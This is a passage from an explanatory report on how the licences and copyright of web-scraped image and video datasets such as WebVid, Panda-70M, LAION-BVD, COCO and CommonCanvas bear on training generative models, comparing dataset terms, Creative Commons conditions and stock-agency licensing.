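| Dataset | Source | Clips | Hours of video | Origin of the captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVid-10M | Stock footage | 10.7 million | 52,000 | Descriptions on the website |
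| HD-VILA-100M | YouTube | 103 million | 371,500 | Speech recognition |
| Panda-70M | HD-VILA-100M | 70.7 million | 167,000 | AI models |

The datasets differ in who, if anyone, owns the captions. HD-VILA-100M's captions are transcripts of what people said in the videos. A passage from a lecture or a comedy routine can easily qualify for copyright, though a short alt-text rarely does, and Microsoft cannot license it. AI models wrote Panda-70M's captions, which probably have no copyright in the United States, for the same reason as the labels that Google's software added to CC3M. Snap may therefore have little to license beyond its selection of clips.

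Snap's Panda-70M is derived from Microsoft's HD-VILA-100M. Snap can set conditions on its own contribution, but it can't cancel Microsoft's conditions or the rights of the people who uploaded the videos. A company that wants to train on Panda-70M therefore needs to read both Snap's licence and Microsoft's.

Hochlehnert and colleagues list Panda-70M as one source of OpenVid-1M, and trace Koala-36M, VidGen and VAST-27M to HD-VILA-100M. Someone who downloads OpenVid-1M may therefore face conditions set by Snap, Microsoft, YouTube and the makers of OpenVid-1M, as well as the uploaders' copyright. One can infer very little about the terms of the source datasets from a permissive label on a dataset derived from them.

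Downloading YouTube videos is more contentious than downloading Shutterstock's previews. The previews were ordinary files at fixed addresses, whereas YouTube restricts downloading in its terms of service and streams its videos, so users of these indexes need special software to save the clips. YouTube creators have sued AI companies over this kind of downloading. In 2022, Meta used both the WebVid previews and HD-VILA-100M's YouTube clips to train a component of Make-A-Video that raises the resolution of the output. The YouTube clips were useful for this because their median resolution is 720p, twice that of WebVid's.

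### LAION's controlled access to BVD-RAW

In 2026 LAION and researchers in Tübingen and elsewhere released a video dataset called LAION-BVD (Big Video Dataset). It has several parts with different access rules. The largest, BVD-RAW, contains the video files themselves.

Hochlehnert and colleagues extracted 1.3 billion links to YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion from Common Crawl's archives. They tried to download 130 million of the videos and obtained about 80 million, 97.1% of them from YouTube. The collection totals 13.5 million hours, more than 36 times as much as HD-VILA-100M. To download the videos, they used 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network, which routes requests through household internet connections. They say they did this for reliable access, and note elsewhere in the paper that large video platforms can restrict access.

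LAION's *Access BVD-RAW* limits these files to academic and non-commercial research. Applicants name their institution, describe their research and accept the terms of use, and LAION reviews each request. Successful applicants list the videos they want, and GRASS, the company whose infrastructure LAION uses, copies them to the applicants' storage. The data are free for research institutions, but GRASS may charge up to $2.50 per terabyte for the transfer.

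This restriction is much firmer than LAION's advice about LAION-5B. An institution that accepts the terms has made an agreement with LAION, which knows who the institution is and what it plans to do. If the institution passed the videos to a company for commercial training, LAION could probably claim a breach of contract. The uploaders are not parties to the agreement, so they would have to rely on their copyright.

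When people asked LAION to remove a picture from its image dataset LAION-5B, it told them that it stored no originals. It cannot say this about BVD-RAW, because it supplies the originals.

The review process covers only part of the dataset. LAION's *Dataset Versions* describes the other versions as freely available on Hugging Face. They include the list of 1.3 billion links and a collection of 55 million clips, which the page lists among the complete datasets with media files. Those clips come from 2.4 million of the same videos and total 168,000 hours, slightly more than Panda-70M. LAION's release announcement says that LAION-BVD as a whole is exclusively for research and not for commercial use. It also encourages users to respect creators' copyright and the platforms' terms, although the collection consists almost entirely of YouTube downloads.

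### What a buyer gets from Shutterstock

Shutterstock sells access to the kind of footage that WebVid listed for free. Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple all made agreements with it in the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to a Reuters report cited in iClarified's *Apple Signed Deal With Shutterstock for AI Training Data* (2024). The agreements covered hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files for training. Meta had presented a model trained on Shutterstock's previews in September 2022. Its later agreement does not prove that Meta thought it had needed permission, since a company may also pay for better files or to avoid a dispute. Shutterstock has since named OpenAI, Runway and Black Forest Labs among the AI companies it works with.

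In December 2024 Shutterstock introduced a "research license", a cheaper option for developers who are not ready to pay for a full commercial licence. The first customer was Lightricks, which planned to train its open-source video model, LTX Video, on HD and 4K footage, according to Shutterstock (2024). "Research" means something different here than in LAION's terms. Lightricks is a company developing its own model, and it would not qualify for BVD-RAW if its purpose was commercial.

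Shutterstock's main offering is permission to use a video. Suppose a videographer films a heron and supplies the clip to Shutterstock. She may keep the copyright, but she authorises the agency to license the clip to others. A company that buys a training licence therefore has her permission through the agency, within the limits of the contract. With WebVid, the company would get only her caption and the address of a watermarked preview, and it would need a copyright exception to copy the preview.

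A buyer also receives the full-quality files, which avoids dead links and models that reproduce watermarks. The files come with descriptive metadata, which Shutterstock says may include the age, gender or ethnicity of people in the footage. It takes these details from model releases, the forms in which people consent to the use of their image, but never shares the complete forms or the people's identities. A buyer therefore has to trust the agency that the consent exists, whereas WebVid's users had no information about consent.

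The table compares the conditions for a developer who wants to train a model.

| | WebVid, before its withdrawal | BVD-RAW | Shutterstock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer receives | Addresses and captions | Video files | Video files and metadata |
| Who can get it | Anyone who accepts the terms | Researchers whom LAION approves | Paying customers |
| Commercial training | The terms exclude it | The terms exclude it | Possible with a full commercial licence |
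| Permission to copy the videos | None; the user needs an exception | None; the user needs an exception | Part of the licence |
| Payment to the videos' makers | None | None | A share of the revenue |

Contributors receive 20% of the revenue from data licensing, Shutterstock's head of data licensing, Daniel Mandell, told the news site VentureBeat. *Shutterstock creates first-ever ‘AI research license’* also reports his estimate that only around 1% of contributors have opted out of the research licence. This may mean that most contributors are content with the arrangement, but some may not know they can opt out or may not think it worth the trouble.

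Contributors are included unless they object. Shutterstock added the opt-out in January 2023, after the first wave of agreements had begun, and planned separate settings for images and videos from August 2024. The opt-out applies to future datasets. If Reyl opts out today, Shutterstock should leave her heron clip out of the next dataset it sells, but a company that already has the clip can still train on it for as long as its contract allows.

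## First view: whoever trains a model must follow the written terms

Many photographers have given written permission to copy their pictures, with limits. People who hold the first view argue that a developer can't accept the permission and ignore the limits. If Reyl offers her heron photograph for non-commercial use only, a company that copies it to train a commercial model has no permission from her. The same goes for a dataset's own terms, at least for the parts its publisher owns. A researcher who agreed to WebVid's non-commercial terms to get the list of clips must follow them.

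All this assumes that developers need permission. A Creative Commons licence does not apply where a copyright exception covers the use, and Creative Commons (2025), the non-profit behind the licences, believes that copyright law often permits AI training. The University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* nevertheless advises authors to act as if training needed permission, because if it doesn't, there is nothing they can do about it. Creative Commons warns, however, that a restrictive licence may fail to stop training and still prevent uses that the author would welcome, such as translation.

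### Developers who keep to the licences

Some developers follow the licences without waiting for the courts. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues describe how they chose the public training data for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. They hold that training data should have the copyright holder's permission, through either written consent or a permissive licence. Where the law is unclear, they take the cautious option because they assume that most owners of such material did not intend it for training.

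The most important unclear point is whether a model is a derivative work, meaning a transformed version of its training data. Van Oort's team calls the question unresolved but proceeds as if the answer could be yes, for two reasons. Training arguably transforms the data by letting them influence the model's weights, and models sometimes memorise parts of the data. Both reasons also apply to image generators.

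On this assumption, they leave out no-derivatives material because the model might be a derivative, and share-alike material because the model might then have to carry the same licence, which a commercial developer may not want. They also leave out non-commercial material because the corpus is meant for commercial models too. This leaves public-domain material, works under CC0 (a waiver of all rights) and works under the plain attribution licence, CC BY.

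Following this rule can mean training on worse text. The Dutch team could not include Wikipedia because it uses a share-alike licence. Instead, they took facts from Wikidata, a CC0 database, and used software to turn them into Dutch sentences, which by their own account still fell short of human writing.

Other developers accept a different set of licences. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) also excludes non-commercial and no-derivatives text, but it accepts share-alike text. It follows the Open Definition, a published standard that requires that anyone may use, change and share a work for any purpose. KL3M, a similar collection that excludes share-alike text, consists almost entirely of government documents.

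Kandpal and colleagues concede that someone who chose an open licence may never have thought of AI training, but they point out that most open licences cover all media and formats, including ones invented later. On this reading, CC BY permits training. The first view is therefore useful to developers as well as photographers, since a company that follows the licences doesn't have to rely on a copyright exception.

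### The acts that each condition covers

The wording of the licences supports the first view less consistently than these policies suggest, because the four conditions in version 4.0, the current Creative Commons text, restrict different acts.

| Condition | What it restricts | Effect on training inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial (NC) | Copying or sharing the work for a commercial purpose | Applies from the first download |
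| Attribution (BY) | Sharing the work, changed or unchanged, without credit | None until the company shares the work |
| Share-alike (SA) | Sharing an adapted version under a different licence | None until the company shares an adaptation |
| No derivatives (ND) | Sharing an adapted version at all | None until the company shares an adaptation |

In the licences, "sharing" material means providing it to the public. Most of the copying in training happens privately, on a company's own computers. A company can breach the non-commercial limit just by downloading Reyl's photograph and training on it, but whether it breaches the other three limits depends on what it later releases.

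Flickr photographs in older datasets such as COCO carry version 2.0 of the Creative Commons licences. In that version, the no-derivatives licences give no right to make an adaptation, even in private. The no-derivatives licences in version 4.0 allow people to make adaptations as long as they don't share them.

Under version 4.0, anyone with permission to use a work may also make the technical changes that the use requires, and those changes never create an adaptation. Saving Reyl's photograph in another format for the training software therefore does not trigger the share-alike or no-derivatives condition.

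### What counts as non-commercial

The licences define a non-commercial use as one "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, whether a use qualifies depends on its purpose, regardless of whether the user is a company or a charity. The definition includes the word "primarily" because almost every activity has some connection to commerce.

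A university that trains an image generator for a research paper is the easiest case. Its purpose is to learn something and publish it, and paying the researchers doesn't change that. If the university trains the model to sell access to it, the use is commercial even though the university is a non-profit.

The university can probably also pay a company for the computing power. The closest precedent is *Great Minds v. FedEx Office*, a 2018 American appeals court decision. Great Minds publishes school mathematics materials under a non-commercial licence. Some school districts paid FedEx to photocopy them, and Great Minds argued that FedEx was itself using the materials commercially. The court held that the licence allowed the schools to use a copy shop. By the same logic, a university does not lose its permission by renting Amazon's servers. A cloud company that assembled the pictures itself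 and sold training runs on them would have a weaker case, because FedEx copied only what the schools asked it to.

A company's research lab is harder to judge. If its researchers train a model to measure how often image generators memorise photographs, publish the results and delete the model, the use could well be non-commercial. If they train a prototype of next year's product, the purpose is commercial advantage, even though nobody has paid yet. Most industrial research, including Meta's Make-A-Video, falls between these two cases, and the definition gives no formula for weighing a paper against a possible product.

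A developer that releases its model weights for free may still fall outside the licence, because "commercial advantage" is broader than payment. A charity that releases a model for anyone to use is probably within the licence, but a company that gives away one model to attract customers to a paid one probably is not. The test is the developer's purpose when it copied the photographs, so a later change of plan would not make the earlier copying unlawful. However, a new commercial training run on the stored photographs would be a new use that the licence would not cover.

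A paid image-generation service is the clearest commercial use, whether or not it makes a profit. Creative Commons gives the example of a commercial book of essays, which can't include an essay licensed only for non-commercial use, even if that essay is a small part of the book. On this view, anyone training a model for a paid service needs the owner's permission to use a photograph under a non-commercial licence, even if it is one of two billion in the dataset.

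Photographers can't redefine "non-commercial" in a Creative Commons licence. If Reyl writes beside her licence that the term excludes all AI training, Creative Commons does not regard her explanation as part of the licence, and a university could still rely on the standard text.

### Credit for millions of photographers

Under the attribution condition, a company that publishes a photograph as part of a training set must keep any creator's name, copyright notice, references to the licence and its disclaimer, and link to the original that the photographer supplied. It must also name the licence, link to it and say whether it changed the picture.

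This information takes a lot of text for one photograph, let alone 70 million, but the licence lets people give it "in any reasonable manner", and a link to a page that contains it may be enough. A list of source addresses published with the model could therefore meet the condition if each address leads to a page that shows the photographer's name and licence, as Flickr photo pages normally do.

The image addresses in most datasets would not be enough, because they open only the picture and not the page it appeared on. A developer could use COCO's Flickr photo numbers to build a list of those pages, but for LAION-5B and CommonPool someone would have to find each page again.

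Creative Commons asks for less than this in its advice on AI training, where it suggests that attribution "could be a simple link to the source of the dataset". That works if the dataset lists the photographers, but otherwise one link for millions of people is hard to reconcile with the wording of the licence.

The University of Aberdeen doubts that a language model can meet the attribution condition, since any sentence it generates results from training on hundreds of thousands of works. Kandpal and colleagues agree that tracing a model's output to particular training examples is still a research problem, though crediting sources when passing on the data is fairly easy. But the licence requires credit for material that someone shares, not for a work's influence on a model. Someone who shares a generated picture of a heron must credit Reyl only if it reproduces or adapts her photograph. Someone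 who releases the model's weights must credit her only if the weights contain the photograph, and courts have disagreed on whether weights contain the works used in training.

The GPT-NL team assumes that a model is a transformed version of its training data. If so, anyone who releases a model trained on CC BY works is sharing those works in modified form and would have to credit their creators. Choosing only CC BY material avoids the other three conditions, but not attribution.

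### Share-alike and no derivatives

The share-alike and no-derivatives conditions matter only if the model, or a picture it generates, is what the licence calls "Adapted Material". This means material based on the original work and changed in a way that requires the owner's permission. The licence does not extend the owner's rights, so a model is an adaptation under the licence only if it is one under copyright law. Van Oort and colleagues assume a model might be one. A developer who rejects that assumption can train on share-alike photographs and release the model on any terms.

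If the assumption is right, developers who publicly share models or outputs based on share-alike content would have to use the same licence as the original works, according to Creative Commons. Supporters regard this as the purpose of the condition. Szkalej and Senftleben write in *Share Alike and ML*, their University of Amsterdam study, that many commons-based projects rely on share-alike clauses to prevent misappropriation of open knowledge. A photographer who let everyone use her work might reasonably object if a company turned it into a model that nobody else may copy.

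However, the condition would do little to stop that company. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the generated pictures, it never shares the model, so share-alike would apply only to pictures that are themselves adaptations of someone's photograph. The condition would therefore burden a non-profit that releases its weights to the public more than a company that keeps them secret, which is odd for a condition intended to protect sharing.

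Mixing licences makes the problem worse, because each share-alike licence requires adaptations to be released under its own terms. The table is based on the assumption that a released model is an adaptation of every picture in its training set.

| Licences in the training set | Terms on which a developer could release the model |
|---|---|
| BY only | Any, with credit |
| BY and BY-SA | BY-SA or a compatible licence |
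| BY and BY-NC | Non-commercial terms |
| BY-SA and BY-NC | None that satisfies both |
| BY-SA and BY-NC-SA | None that satisfies both |
| Any mixture that includes ND | None |

Creative Commons gives a BY-SA photograph and a BY-NC photograph as an example of material that people may not remix together, because an adaptation of the first must allow commercial use and an adaptation of the second can't. People may still include both in one dataset, because an unaltered photograph in a collection is not an adaptation. The conflict would arise only when a developer released a model trained on both.

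### What happens when a developer breaks the terms

Under version 4.0, a user who fails to comply automatically loses the licence for that work, even if the owner hasn't sent a notice or gone to court. Any further copying by that user is infringement unless an exception covers it. Other users keep their licences.

The licence is reinstated automatically if the user corrects the violation within 30 days of discovering it, although the owner may still claim for the violation itself. This works well for a missing credit, which a company can add in an afternoon. It is much less clear how a company would correct a commercial training run on photographs licensed only for non-commercial use. Deleting the files would stop further copying but wouldn't undo the training, and retraining a large model without the photographs could take longer than 30 days. Version 2.0, which covers COCO's photographs,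 has no such grace period.

How much a breach costs depends on whether the broken term was a condition of the permission or only a promise. If Reyl permits copying on condition that users credit her, someone who copies without credit has no permission and infringes her copyright. If she permits copying and the user separately promises to credit her, the permission still holds when the user breaks the promise, and Reyl can sue only for breach of contract. She would then normally recover her financial loss, which may be close to nothing for a photograph she gave away. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 per work for infringement without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. To qualify for these awards, the owner must normally have registered the copyright before the infringement began, and most people who post photographs on Flickr probably have not.

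The leading American case on this point is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that released free software for controlling model trains. Its licence let others distribute the files provided that they kept the credits and described their changes. A company used some of the files in its own product and did neither. The trial court treated these requirements as promises, but the appeals court, relying on the words "provided that", held that they were conditions. It also recognised that a creator can have an economic interest in such terms without charging money.

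Creative Commons licences leave less room for that argument, because the user's rights are "expressly made subject to the following conditions". The non-commercial limit is firmer still. Earlier versions listed it among the restrictions on the user, but in version 4.0 Creative Commons moved it into the grant of permission itself, and its drafting notes call it a limitation on the grant and "not a condition per se". Commercial use of an NC photograph therefore falls outside the permission altogether, rather than breaking a condition attached to it.

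Dataset terms are more mixed. The non-commercial limit in WebVid's terms works like the one in a Creative Commons licence, at least for whatever rights the Oxford team had in the list, but the ban on disparaging the content works differently. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about a video game, another American appeals court held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves a right that copyright gives the owner. Copyright doesn't include a right to stop criticism, so disparaging WebVid's clips would be at most a breach of contract.

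### How terms accumulate when datasets merge

Developers seldom train on a single dataset, and a restriction on one source can apply to the whole collection. For example, despite its name, LAION-C uses pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose terms allow only non-commercial research and education. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted 4,368 of these photographs in 30 ways each, such as by covering them with shapes, to test how well vision models work on distorted images. They released the 131,040 distorted pictures under a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, to comply with ImageNet's terms.

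The two sets of terms still don't match exactly. CC BY-NC would allow someone to make a free poster from a LAION-C picture, but the older terms would not, because a poster is neither research nor education. Someone who reads only the newer licence could breach the older terms without knowing they exist.

PixVerve-95K is closer to ordinary training data. In *PixVerve*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) assembled 95,735 very large pictures to train image generators. Many came from Pexels and Unsplash, photo-sharing sites that allow commercial use. Others came from two existing datasets, one under the permissive MIT licence and one under CC BY-NC 4.0. The team generated some with Google's Nano Banana Pro. They released the whole collection under CC BY-NC 4.0.

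The strictest source would have required this licence anyway, although the stated reason for choosing it is "to prevent unauthorized commercial exploitation". One restricted source was enough to rule out commercial use of the merged collection. A company could still get many of the photographs directly from Pexels or Unsplash on more generous terms, but without the captions, the filtering and the enlargement to 100 million pixels, which were most of the work.

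A licence record for each picture lets a dataset's users separate the sources again. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) lists the terms of six datasets that researchers use to evaluate image generators. One of them, FFHQ, contains 70,000 portraits from Flickr. NVIDIA released the dataset's own materials, such as the metadata, under CC BY-NC-SA, but each portrait keeps the licence its photographer chose, and some of those licences allow commercial use.

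Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences supports this arrangement by giving every recipient of a work permission directly from the original licensor and barring anyone who passes it on from adding terms that restrict that permission. A company could therefore use the CC BY portraits to train a commercial model, however the collection is labelled. To identify them, though, it would probably start with the metadata, which NVIDIA licenses for non-commercial use only.

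### Filtering COCO for a commercial model

With COCO's licence field, a company can apply the first view mechanically and keep only the pictures whose licence allows the planned use.

The example below uses an invented set of 1,000 pictures, not COCO's real totals. Its proportions come from *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which counted the licences on about 98 million pictures from Flickr, the site COCO's pictures also came from. The count includes no pictures from COCO's two remaining categories, United States government works and works with no known restrictions.

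| Licence | Pictures out of 1,000 | Suitable for a commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| BY-NC-SA | 290 | No |
| BY-NC-ND | 264 | No |
| BY | 174 | Yes |
| BY-NC | 128 | No |
| BY-SA | 95 | Yes under the Common Pile's rule, no under GPT-NL's |
| BY-ND | 49 | No under either rule |

Removing the non-commercial pictures leaves 318. Then removing the no-derivatives pictures leaves 269, the number the Common Pile's rule would allow. GPT-NL's stricter rule also excludes the share-alike pictures and leaves 174. If COCO had the same proportions, its roughly 120,000 captioned pictures would shrink to about 32,000 under the Common Pile's rule or 21,000 under GPT-NL's. The real figures may differ, because COCO's makers chose photographs that show particular objects. Anyone with the annotation file can get the real figures with a few lines of code.

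The licences have different numbers in COCO's original file and in the Hugging Face copy. A developer who took the numbers for BY and BY-SA from the copy and applied them to the original file would keep 438 of the 1,000 pictures, but 264 of those would be under BY-NC-ND, the most restrictive licence on the list.

After filtering, the company has permission from the photographers whose pictures remain, provided the licence field is correct. It must credit them if it publishes the pictures.

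### CommonCanvas, a model trained on licensed pictures

The first view would be impractical if there were too few openly licensed photographs to train a general image generator. Gokaslan and colleagues tested this with CommonCanvas. They started from YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Creative Commons items from Flickr, and downloaded the pictures again at high resolution. They left out around 30 million with no-derivatives licences because the law is unsettled on whether a model is a derivative work.

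They divided the rest by whether the licence allows commercial use. The commercial set has 26.2 million pictures, and the non-commercial set adds 40.8 million, for a total of 67.0 million. They trained separate models on the two sets so that a company could use a model trained only on pictures licensed for commercial use.

Fewer than a third of the pictures came with any text, and some of that text was only the name of a camera. The team therefore used BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, to write all the captions. BLIP-2 was trained on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and the part of CommonCanvas that reads prompts was also trained on LAION data. A strict follower of the first view might object that unlicensed pictures contributed indirectly to the model. Gokaslan and colleagues reply that the captions are short and lose most of what is distinctive about a picture. For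 example, BLIP-2 described a drawing of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears".

To measure quality, people were shown pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, one by CommonCanvas and one by Stable Diffusion 2. They preferred the small commercial model's picture in 37% of the comparisons and the small non-commercial model's in 38%. Excluding the non-commercial photographs removed 61% of the training pictures but lowered the preference rate by only about one percentage point. A larger model, trained on the full set, showed no statistically significant difference from Stable Diffusion 2. The comparison did not include a large model trained only on the commercial set, but the results for the small models suggest that such a model would have done about as well.

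The team also trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on different amounts of LAION data. By automatic measures, 10 million pictures gave about the same quality as 1.1 billion. These results weaken the argument that developers need billions of pictures and so have to ignore licences, but they don't refute it, because Stable Diffusion 2 dates from 2022 and newer generators are far better. CommonCanvas was also weaker than Stable Diffusion 2 at faces and paintings, and its training photographs were about ten years old.

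CommonCanvas does not satisfy every version of the first view. Its commercial set includes 9.3 million share-alike pictures, which GPT-NL's rule would exclude. The larger set combines BY-SA with BY-NC-SA. If a model were an adaptation of all its training pictures, no licence would allow anyone to release the models trained on that set. The team excluded no-derivatives pictures because the law is unclear on whether a model is an adaptation, but the same uncertainty affects the share-alike pictures they kept.

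Following every photographer's licence also doesn't guarantee that a model's output is free of other people's rights. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports tests of CommonCanvas-XL-C, a later model trained only on Creative Commons photographs. Prompts as simple as "Spider Man" produced recognisable pictures of the character, and the model also generated Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. According to the paper, the training set contains no copyrighted imagery of these characters, yet the paper prints examples from the set that it labels as Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse. These could easily be photographs of costumes or toys. A photographer who releases her picture of a man in a Spider-Man costume under a Creative Commons licence can't give permission on Marvel's behalf.

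## Second view: only the owners of the images can give permission

The second view rests on an old legal rule that nobody can give what they do not have. A dataset's publisher can't give permission on a photographer's behalf, just as a photographer can't give it on Marvel's. If LAION doesn't own Reyl's heron photograph, its permission to use the photograph has no legal effect.

A dataset's terms, broad or narrow, therefore don't affect permission to use the images. Google lets anyone use CC3M "for any purpose", while WebVid's terms allowed only non-commercial research, but a company that trains on either has no permission from the people who made the pictures or clips. The terms still matter for captions and annotations, to the extent that the publisher owns them, but nobody can train an image generator on captions alone.

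The first and second views agree about photographs whose owners have published them under a Creative Commons licence, but differ about photographs without a licence, which are far more common. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, found about 467 million Creative Commons items on Flickr and estimated that they made up at most 2.3% of the site's photographs. Flickr, unlike most websites, invites its users to choose such a licence. On the second view, an owner who has said nothing has not given permission, because copyright applies automatically, without any notice.

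Dataset publishers mostly accept that they can't license the images. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019), a proposal for standard dataset terms, noted that the makers of COCO and ImageNet claimed no ownership of the images. The dispute is about what this means for people who train models on the images.

In the United States, someone who copies a photograph in the honest belief that a dataset's licence covers it still infringes the copyright. A court may reduce the minimum award from $750 to $200 per work because of that belief, but normally not if the copy carried a copyright notice.

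One objection is that owners can give permission without writing it down. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected an artist's claim against Google for showing thumbnails of her pictures in its image search. She had put the pictures online without blocking search engines, and the court treated this as consent to the usual ways search engines display images. A developer could argue that Reyl consented to training in the same way, although image search was a familiar service that sent visitors to the artist's site, and few people who posted photographs in 2010 could have expected them to be used to train a model that makes new ones.

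Writing to two billion owners is also impractical, but agencies such as Shutterstock already collect permission from many contributors and sell it in bulk. CommonCanvas also performed reasonably well after training on 70 million openly licensed pictures. A more serious problem with this view is that if a copyright exception covers training, the owner's permission is unnecessary. The ownership rule means that a dataset's publisher can't authorise training on the images, but it doesn't establish that training needs authorisation.

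### The charge of data laundering

In *AI Data Laundering*, the writer and programmer Andy Baio (2022) accused technology companies of leaving data collection and model training to non-commercial organisations, which lets the companies "avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He accepted that it was unclear whether training on copyrighted works was infringement, but argued that infringement is harder to prove when the collecting and training happen in a non-commercial setting.

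WebVid's compilers relied on a British exception for non-commercial research, and Meta then used the clips to train Make-A-Video. Similarly, a non-profit compiled LAION-5B, and companies then used it to train commercial image generators. In both cases, the organisation that chose the material did so for research, and the company that trained on it could say it had used a published dataset.

The usual reply is that researchers and companies each make their own copies and are responsible for their own use. When LAION released LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, it kept a ten-terabyte version with the images for internal use and told everyone else to download the images again "due to licensing issues". A company that does so needs its own legal justification, because a research exception that covered LAION's copies doesn't cover the company's. Reyl has the same claim against the company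 as if it had found her heron image without LAION's dataset.

This reply is correct about copyright law, so "laundering" is a misleading word if it suggests that the pictures become free of their owners' claims. But the reply does not fully answer Baio's complaint about accountability. An owner can sue only if she knows who copied her work, and a public dataset makes that hard to discover. When Hong and colleagues wrote their audit, the paper that introduced CommonPool had about 400 citations, while the DataComp datasets had been downloaded 2.2 million times. Many of those downloads may be repeats or automated requests, but most users have probably never said publicly what they did with the data.

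Lee and colleagues add that users may not realise how much responsibility they have taken on, because they may assume the compiler has already dealt with the owners' consent. An engineer who sees a university's name and an attribution licence could easily make this mistake.

The reply about separate copies is weakest when the researchers also train the model. If a university trains an image generator and publishes the weights, a company can build a product on them without downloading any of the photographs. The company then has no copies of the photographs, unless the weights themselves contain them. Baio's charge covers model training as well as data collection, so the reply addresses only part of it.

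### How owners object, and what filters miss

The CommonPool audit by Lee and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to find out whether the owners of web-scraped images had expressed any wishes about how the images were used. The audit covered two English-language samples, with 4.8 million and 47.7 million downloadable images. The first three results in the table come from the larger sample, and the results for website terms and robots.txt come from the smaller one.

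| Signal | How Lee and colleagues looked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption | Searched for "©", "copr." and similar text | 98,555 images (0.21%) |
| Copyright notice in the picture | Extracted visible text with software, then searched it in the same way | 38,697 images (0.08%) |
| Copyright field in the file's metadata | Checked whether the field was empty | 1.09 million images (2.28%) |
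| Watermark | Checked 955 random pictures by hand | 106 pictures (11%) |
| Website terms | Read the terms of the 50 most common hosts | 60% of these hosts' pictures are on sites that prohibit scraping |
| robots.txt | Downloaded the files of the same hosts and compared the rules for different crawlers | 93% of pictures whose host names OpenAI's crawler are on sites that block it completely |

In the larger sample, 1.22 million images had a copyright notice in at least one of the three places, which scales up to about 122 million in all of CommonPool. In the smaller sample, at most 747 of the 123,096 images with a notice had one in more than one place. A filter that searched only the captions would have found fewer than one in ten of the images with a notice.

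The figure of 122 million includes some notices that give permission, because Lee and colleagues also searched for the names of the six Creative Commons licences. It may also include copyright fields that contain only a name the photographer once entered in the camera's settings. The roughly 97% of images without a notice are not free to use, since their owners did not need to add one. The audit shows how often owners visibly claimed their rights, but is a poor guide to how many would agree to training.

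Watermarks are probably a better sign that an owner wants to control or charge for a picture. Lee and colleagues estimate that 9% to 13% of CommonPool's images are watermarked. They also checked 1,308 random images from LAION-5B by hand and found watermarks on 176, or 13.5%. LAION had estimated that 6.1% of its English-language images were watermarked.

LAION's watermark scores were a weak filter. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, they identified about half of the watermarked pictures in the sample, and two thirds of the pictures they flagged had no watermark. Meta used the same cut-off to remove watermarked images from the training data for Make-A-Video, so it may have kept about half of them. Newer detectors also performed poorly. One found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test set but only 52% of those in pictures from CommonPool. Detectors often flag other text in a picture, such as a shop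 sign, as a watermark.

The 50 hosts account for about 44% of the smaller sample, so about 26% of the whole sample is known to come from sites that prohibit scraping. The true share could be much higher, because nobody read the other sites' terms. A third of the 50 hosts' pictures come from sites that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes. For almost half, the host's terms gave no useful information about licensing, often because the host was only a storage service. A ban on scraping is also the website's decision, and the owner of an image may disagree with it. Reyl might not mind if someone trained on her heron despite a ban, or she might object even though the site allows it.

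Lee and colleagues suspect that many sites withdrew their consent after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt files, and CommonPool draws on its archives from 2014 to 2022. Yet many sites in the sample now have a robots.txt rule for Common Crawl's crawler, and 89% of the pictures on those sites are on ones that block it completely. CommonPool still directs new users to the pictures, and the download software doesn't identify itself as one of the blocked crawlers. Among pictures on sites with a general rule for crawlers, only 3.9% are on sites that block all crawlers.

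Lee and colleagues recommend that nobody train on a work unless its owner has opted in, which is close to the second view. They also want future datasets to record the page where each picture appeared, so that users can look for the owner's conditions.

### Audits of licence labels

Under the second view, the licence label on a dataset's page is also less reliable as a guide to permission, because it can be correct for the publisher's own contribution without covering the pictures. Many labels are missing or wrong even for that contribution.

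Researchers noticed the problem before image generators became popular. Rajbahadur and colleagues (2021), in *Can I use this publicly available dataset to build commercial AI software?*, studied six image datasets, including COCO, and found that using five of them commercially risked violating licences. They questioned whether the makers of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, could license it at all. Those pictures came from a larger collection that other researchers had gathered through search engines. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) covered 40 image datasets and found no clear licence for most of them.

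*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger audit, though of text datasets. A team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced the licences of 1,858 datasets back to the datasets' makers and compared them with the labels on three websites. On each site, around 70% of the datasets had no licence label. By reading papers and project pages, the team reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%.

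The team also found that 66% of the labels on Hugging Face put a dataset in the wrong category of use. More than half of these mismatches were less serious, because the datasets allowed commercial use and only lacked a label. The mismatches for restricted datasets are more worrying. Of the 432 datasets whose makers had limited them to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use and 217 without any licence, so it showed a restriction for fewer than a quarter. According to Mahari and colleagues, people often applied the licence of a project's software to its data.

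Even the corrected labels record only what the datasets' makers claimed. Mahari and colleagues warn that a licence has legal force only if the makers have a copyright interest in the dataset. They observe that most developers seem to assume "that they alone own their datasets", but this assumption is almost always false for web-scraped images.

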